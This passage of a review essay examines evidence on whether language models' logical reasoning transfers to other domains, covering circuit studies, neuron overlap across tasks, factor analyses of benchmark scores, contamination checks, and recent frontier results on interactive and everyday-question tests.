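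The order of the stages is therefore the best-supported result. The agreement across eleven laws covers only a narrow kind of reasoning. The problems supply the truth values needed to evaluate each expression, so the model fills in one row of a truth table and never has to search for a proof. The prompts are also short and symbolic, and Chen and colleagues note that longer chains and ordinary language remain untested.

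The analysis covered only problems that a model solved in both the clean and corrupted versions. When the facts came first, these made up about 76% of the pairs for the Qwen3 models but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. The results therefore describe how models succeed on easy problems, whereas most findings that researchers hope to generalise from logic are about how models fail.

### One circuit for letters and words

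Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found with symbols also works with real content. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it preferred C to B as the next token.

The circuit works by correcting an error. The early layers favour B because it already appears in "All A are B". An attention head in a middle layer then responds to the repeated B and makes it less likely, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence. The same circuit worked with numbers in place of letters, or with "each" in place of "all".

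They then tested the circuit on syllogisms with real words. It was still necessary, since ablating it made the model worse. The circuit alone largely restored the model's original performance on believable syllogisms, such as one concluding that all men are mortal, but not on syllogisms with false premises, such as "all people are blond", so other components must have contributed to those.

Another test suggests that those components bring in knowledge of the world. If all pilots are people and all people are blond, the choice between "blond" and "people" as the last word shouldn't depend on the word "pilots". Changing that word weakened the model's preference for the right answer, though the effect varied widely between problems. In the symbolic version, changing the corresponding letter made no difference on average. Studying the symbolic circuit would thus reveal something the model needs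 for real sentences but miss part of what determines its answers.

The circuit also had limits within logic. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, and the model got at least 60% right on only four, none of which contained "no" or "not". The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four, but it was not necessary for five of the others. Some larger models from other families showed a similar pattern of suppression, although more heads seemed to contribute in larger GPT-2 models.

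Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use activations to offer an explanation for the content effect in larger models. To find a direction in activation space that represents validity, they took a model's average activation for arguments it judged valid and subtracted its average for those it judged invalid. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using statements the model judged true or false.

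In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and an unrelated judgment, whether one category includes another, was at most 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could make it call an invalid argument valid. Across ten models, those with more similar validity and plausibility directions tended to have larger content effects. In this case, the overlap causes mistakes, because the model partly conflates whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true.

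### Logic, mathematics and common sense

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison across domains. It covers 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Twenty tasks were formal (nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in code and algorithms). The rest tested language, physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition).

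For each task, they used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They also replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the corrupted version and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks. The table gives the average overlap in percent and the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

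| Kind of task | Overlap with same kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost, same kind | Accuracy lost, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal tasks share many of their most important neurons, and disrupting the neurons that matter most for one formal task greatly harms performance on others. This makes it more plausible that findings about logic also hold in arithmetic and code. They seem less likely to hold in physical and social reasoning, which are closer to everyday common sense and mostly depend on other neurons.

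The average overlap between formal tasks doesn't show how much logic shares with arithmetic. Only 36 of the 190 pairs of formal tasks pair a logic task with an arithmetic task, so the average could be high even if logic and arithmetic overlapped little. When Han and colleagues grouped tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four kinds of task well but not perfectly.

Another problem is that three of the four logic tasks were corrupted only by changing "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" The premises and the correct deduction stayed the same, so the method could miss neurons that perform the deduction and find ones that use the question to select an answer.

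The separation from common sense isn't complete either. The 3.1% overlap between formal and other tasks is far above the roughly 0.05% expected for two random sets of this size. When Han and colleagues included the top 5% of neurons, the average overlap was 14.1% between tasks of the same kind and 10.2% between tasks of different kinds. The specialisation is therefore concentrated in the most important neurons, and many less important ones serve several domains.

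A more controlled comparison also found separate circuits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested five models on two tasks that both require finding the structure of an expression. In one, the model had to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence such as "many students study". The circuit for each task performed poorly on the other. A model may therefore handle two tasks differently even if the same description, such as "working out which parts belong together", fits both.

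### When sharing a circuit isn't enough

Overlap between circuits is an imperfect measure of whether two tasks use the same computation. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found little overlap between the circuits for different language tasks, yet those circuits could often do one another's tasks better than they could do reasoning tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance, so low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use separate computations.

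Similarity between activations also does not prove that a model uses the information they represent. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that removing information related to correctness from models' activations changed only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% in a less strict test.

Even when two tasks use the same components, a model may succeed at one and fail at the other. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums written in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. Models did better on the English sums when their circuits for digits and English words overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.75.

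The same held for individual problems. When a sum written in words barely engaged the neurons the model used for digits, the answer was almost always wrong. When it did engage them, the answer was more likely to be right, but still far from certain to be. If logic works the same way, the lack of a shared circuit would predict that a skill won't carry over more reliably than a shared circuit would predict that it will. De Varda and colleagues point out that using the same neurons doesn't show that the model follows the same procedure.

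Harder problems may expose a difference between digits and words. Kisako and colleagues also compared the two, using short calculations such as 2 × 1 + 3, and found similar circuits for both. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0% with digits and 85.2% with words. That drop is much smaller than the median model's on de Varda and colleagues' sums, which used two- and three-digit numbers. The studies differ in other ways, so the size of the numbers may not be the only cause.

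Another difficulty is that a circuit that handles two steps may not have enough layers for ten. A model that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and the hand-made version of BERT that solved SimpleLogic needed a new layer for each round of deductions. A model can avoid this limit by writing down intermediate results in a chain of thought, but none of these circuit studies traces a computation through a long one, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models.

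Training on one task may not help with another, even if the two share a circuit. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons protect a model from interference, in which learning one task disrupts another. If logic and arithmetic share neurons, training on logic will probably change a model's arithmetic, but it could make it worse, as happened with the small Qwen2 model that Marchiafava and colleagues trained on propositional proofs.

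## Comparing scores across models and domains

Training experiments and circuit studies usually cover only a few models, most of them small. Published scores cover hundreds of models and dozens of tests, so they can show whether models rank similarly in different domains. They are much weaker evidence about skill transfer, because nobody controlled what the models had trained on.

### Logic scores and general benchmarks

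A correlation across models measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Holliday and colleagues compared models' accuracy on inferences involving "if", "must" and "might" with three popular measures of general capability, using only the inference patterns that logicians agree about.

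| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with logic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | questions from dozens of school and university subjects | 0.85 |
| Chatbot Arena | which of two models' replies people prefer | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 0.75 |

Models' logic and MMLU scores have a correlation of 0.85, so a straight-line prediction from one would account for 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the other. A model's logic score is therefore a good but imperfect guide to its MMLU score.

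Holliday and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that logical ability predicts general capability. They leave open whether improving a model's logic would improve anything else. Logic scores correlate most strongly with scores on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, whereas we might expect the strongest correlation to be with mathematics if a shared reasoning skill were the main cause. With at most 29 models, though, that order could be due to chance.

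### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability lies behind all of them. The simplest version of this idea is a one-factor model:

score = average for the test + (weight of the test × general ability) + remainder.

The remainder is whatever general ability doesn't account for, including luck. In an invented example with five language models, the average score is 60 for logic and 50 for law, and the weights are 10 and 5.

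| Model | General ability | Logic score | Law score | Logic remainder | Law remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 44 | 38 | 4 | −2 |
| B | −1 | 48 | 49 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 56 | 50 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 68 | 51 | −2 | −4 |
| E | 2 | 84 | 62 | 4 | 2 |

The logic and law scores have a correlation of 0.90, but the parts of those scores that general ability doesn't explain have a correlation of exactly 0. If we already know a model's general ability, its logic score doesn't help us predict its law score. Two domains' scores can therefore be highly correlated even if the domains have no special connection.

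A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. In this example, the loadings are 0.97 for logic and 0.93 for law. When a one-factor model holds exactly, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, here 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.90.

Researchers can't observe a model's general ability directly, so they use factor analysis to infer it from how scores on different benchmarks correlate across models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. If that factor alone accounted for the correlations between benchmarks, any two of the ten would have a correlation of at least 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58.

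Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. For 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, this combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 60% in studies of people.

A dominant factor in language models' scores doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer points out that such a factor is a statistical regularity and need not correspond to a single mechanism. The models also differ in size by a factor of fifty, and developers built each one to outperform the last, whereas people who take the same test don't differ in these ways.

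### Size, release date and contamination

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce a common factor. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% of the variation on GSM8K and 72% on the science test GPQA Diamond. After this correction, the main component still accounted for 77% of the variation, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, so most of the common factor must come from something other than the trend over time.

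Size is the obvious candidate, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They had the models' answers to individual questions, so they could fit a more detailed model:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × g + b × s − d).

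Here g is the model's general ability, s is its extra ability on that benchmark, and d is the question's difficulty. The numbers a and b set how much the question depends on each ability, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then estimated how each ability changes with the number of parameters, adjusting for how developers had trained the models and who had submitted them. The table gives the change for a tenfold increase in parameters, in the fitted model's units. A reliability near 1 means the effect was consistent across repeated analyses with different questions.

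| Ability | Effect of ten times the size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Extra ability on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Extra ability on MATH (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Extra ability on GPQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Extra ability on MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Extra ability on BBH (mixed hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Extra ability on IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

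The general factor rises steeply with size. Apart from knowledge, what is particular to each benchmark hardly changes. (The paper's text describes larger models as slightly worse at MuSR, but this estimate is slightly positive and so unreliable that there is probably no effect to explain.)

Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reaches a similar conclusion from the same leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis extracts a dominant factor that appears to be a stand-in for model size. This factor disappears in Kearns's statistical model, in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. The estimated abilities also predict results on tests left out of the fitting better than an approach based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size.

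Holliday and colleagues report raw correlations, without adjusting for model size. Much of the 0.85 correlation between logic and MMLU scores may therefore just reflect that a 405-billion-parameter model beats a 7-billion-parameter one at both.

A strong general factor can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models set up for chat-style instructions had much higher extra ability at following instructions (1.82 units) but lower extra ability at reasoning about stories (−1.03). The second estimate is less reliable, and neither comes from a controlled experiment. But if the second estimate is right, someone who looked only at the overall ranking would miss a trade-off between the two domains.

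The 4,000 submissions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since many are variations on the same few base models. And a general factor doesn't make the top of a leaderboard trustworthy. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

Contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data, could also raise correlations. A developer who collects more text from the web may pick up the answers to several tests at once. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) checks for this in mathematics. The questions of the 2025 AIME competition became public on 6 February 2025, whereas MATH-500 is older than all the models in the comparison. If leaked AIME questions had helped, models released after that date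 should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 models with similar MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better on AIME, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

This rules out a large effect better than a modest one. It also can't detect leaks that raise both scores together, which are the most likely to create a false correlation.

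### Low correlations and small samples

Some pairs of tests seem to have little in common. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is 0.04.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark built from 43 small grid worlds. A model first explores a world without being given a goal. It must then predict hidden parts of the world, notice when one of the world's rules changes, or reach a target arrangement. AutumnBench scores correlated at 0.26 with scores on the 2025 AIME and at 0.89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

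The AutumnBench worlds are formal in the sense that each is a short program with exact rules, but the model isn't told the rules. Debugging, where a programmer must experiment to find out what the code is doing, plausibly has more in common with this than competition mathematics, where the problem states everything. Warrier and colleagues found that models experimented poorly. People restarted every world at least once, apparently to test their guesses, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds.

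Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar split with visual pattern puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Models' scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, but at only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks.

All these figures come from very few models. Krakauer accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, the main AutumnBench experiment has five models, and the 0.87 for visual puzzles comes from six. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.9. The low correlations justify larger comparisons, but they can't outweigh an analysis of 156 models.

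A low correlation can also mean that a test has become too easy. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) compares several benchmarks with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The correlation is 0.90 for GPQA and 0.87 for the 2025 AIME, but 0.49 for MATH-500. The line that best fits the MATH-500 scores is

MATH-500 score = 90.8 + 0.267 × Humanity's Last Exam score.

A model that gets nothing right on Humanity's Last Exam would still be expected to score about 91% on MATH-500, and one that gets 30% right would be expected to score about 99%. When all the models score within the top few points, small chance differences can change their ranking. Different rankings on the two tests therefore don't show that the mathematics in MATH-500 has little to do with the skills the harder exam requires.

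Even tests of the same subject disagree to some extent, and comparisons between subjects should allow for that. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is based on pairs of models:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

Kendall's τ between model rankings on the 2024 AIME and on other mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. At 0.62, 19% of model pairs are in opposite orders on the two tests. If rankings in logic and law disagreed about that often, we would have no reason to attribute the disagreement to the change of subject.

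The usual domain names may not match the real divisions either. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, scores on school mathematics and programming had the highest correlation, at 0.90, followed by competition mathematics and graduate science, at 0.86. School mathematics and graduate science had the lowest, at 0.47. The two mathematics tests thus belong to different groups, one for fairly routine procedures and one for hard problems with many steps. On this evidence, a finding about long logic proofs might carry over better to difficult science questions than to school arithmetic.

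Krakauer also removed the main component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. With five tests, this alone forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. The negative correlations therefore don't show that improving one ability tends to weaken another.

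### Tests that share a format

Psychologists judge a set of tests by whether tests of the same ability agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both standards to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis.

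Models' scores on different reasoning benchmarks were correlated, but often no more strongly than their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would get a question right, first from one ability shared by both benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from each other at least as much as they differed from knowledge benchmarks.

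Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor, which could be strong enough to hide a real distinction between reasoning and knowledge. Until someone separates the two, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

One of the tests, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias but seems to measure reasoning instead. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it fails to notice that the text doesn't answer the question. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

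How a test is marked also mattered. For benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues predicted how well each pair of benchmarks would agree from whether they tested the same concept and whether they used the same format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key exactly, and free answers marked by another language model. A shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for a shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the marking, a shared concept no longer predicted better agreement.

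Scores on logic and open-ended work are hard to compare because the scoring format usually changes along with the domain. A logic test usually has an answer key, while a test of advice or explanation usually relies on a judge.

Shared format can't fully explain these correlations, though. Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people's votes rather than an answer key, had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on Holliday and colleagues' yes-or-no logic questions. Either the general factor is strong enough to produce a correlation across different formats, or voters were rewarding some of the same qualities that the logic questions measure.

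### Predicting performance on looser tasks

Agreement between benchmarks is useful mainly if it helps predict how a model will do on something else, a property called predictive validity. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising an indirect request, and spotting a physically impossible event in a story.

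To test whether the commonsense scores had predictive value beyond general ability, they also used three control tests. These cover English grammar, graduate-level science, and a mix of formal logic, abstract algebra and college mathematics. They then trained a simple statistical predictor on five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores. They measured its success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for anything worse. The table gives R² for predicting accuracy on the two tasks where commonsense scores helped most.

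| Task | From size and control tests | With commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' false beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Physically plausible stories | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Together, model size and scores on the control tests of grammar, science, logic and mathematics were almost useless for predicting performance on these tasks. This is some evidence against the view that formal tests can stand in for less formal ones. If one general ability determined all the scores, the control tests should have predicted performance about as well as the commonsense benchmarks did.

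The evidence is limited, however. The experiment covers only six model families, and some tasks have fewer than 100 questions. The control score also mixes logic with other subjects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a logic score. In a separate analysis that adjusted for model size, family and the control tests, none of the correlations between commonsense benchmarks and tasks remained statistically significant.

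Commonsense benchmarks didn't predict looser tasks in general either. They didn't help predict how well models from new families recognised emotions or sarcasm, and some correlations with implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it) were negative. Matching benchmarks to tasks by type of common sense helped only in some cases. Benchmarks of physical and event knowledge tended to agree most closely with tasks of the same type, though not consistently, and the social benchmark showed an advantage in one of two comparisons. Over all pairs, however, matched benchmarks and tasks agreed less closely than mismatched ones. On average, a model's rank out of 23 differed by six places between a benchmark and a task.

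Wording affected the predictions as well. Scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, but 0.35 when WinoGrande was paraphrased. Like the experiments that changed the words of a logic problem, this suggests that a score can depend on features of the text that have little to do with the ability being tested. Another possible explanation is that the paraphrased version measures common sense better than the original, and the false-belief task doesn't measure common sense.

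### Formal and looser domains at the frontier

The best models' scores are hard to compare across domains, because a gap such as 90% on one test and 60% on another may reflect only how hard the questions are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used time as a common scale in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

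In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly one to a few hours in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. For using a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, so the rate of progress carried over to this domain much better than the level did. Self-driving cars improved more slowly. All these tasks have outcomes that someone can check, so the comparison doesn't extend to questions of judgment. Its figures are also well out of date.

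In mathematics, progress since then has been very fast. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard research-level problems, was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of formal test. Like AutumnBench, it puts the player in small interactive worlds without explaining the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of its worlds when it was released in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1%. Yet by early 2026 the best models had almost mastered ProofGrid's basic proofs. So at that time, being good at reasoning from stated rules did not make models good at discovering unstated ones.

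The gap soon narrowed. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra's two scores on the same test differ by about 30 points, which is more than many of the differences that people attribute to domains.

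Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 everyday questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and slight variation of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text questions.

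The best models do well on both the hardest mathematics and easy everyday questions, so these results together don't fit a simple division between strong performance in formal domains and weak performance in informal ones. The models' remaining errors on the everyday questions are mostly errors of perception. But *Humanity's First Exam* has definite answers, so it leaves out questions on which informed people disagree.

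### When everything improves at once

Scores in mathematics, programming, science and everyday reasoning have all risen together, but this does not by itself show that skill in one domain spreads to the others, because AI companies train their models on all these domains at once. Suppose a company adds 100,000 logic puzzles and 100,000 legal questions to a model's training, and its scores in logic and law both rise by ten points. The published scores would look the same whether the puzzles improved the model's legal reasoning, the legal questions did so on their own, or the company also made the model larger.

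The controlled training grids avoid this problem, but they use small models. For the largest models, the nearest substitute is a new kind of test that developers haven't had time to prepare for, since any success on it must come from abilities the models acquired elsewhere. By that standard, models showed almost no transfer on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. Scores rose later, but developers could by then train on similar games, so the rise may or may not reflect transfer.

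AutumnBench offers a somewhat cleaner comparison, since its creators keep some of the problems private and it has attracted less attention. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5% overall, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. Anthropic probably didn't train Opus specifically for this test, so the gain may well reflect a more general improvement. Opus's score is still far below the 90.2% that Warrier and colleagues report for people, a figure based on the better attempts at each problem. The scores also don't show whether the gain came from training on mathematics, programming, other games, or more of everything.
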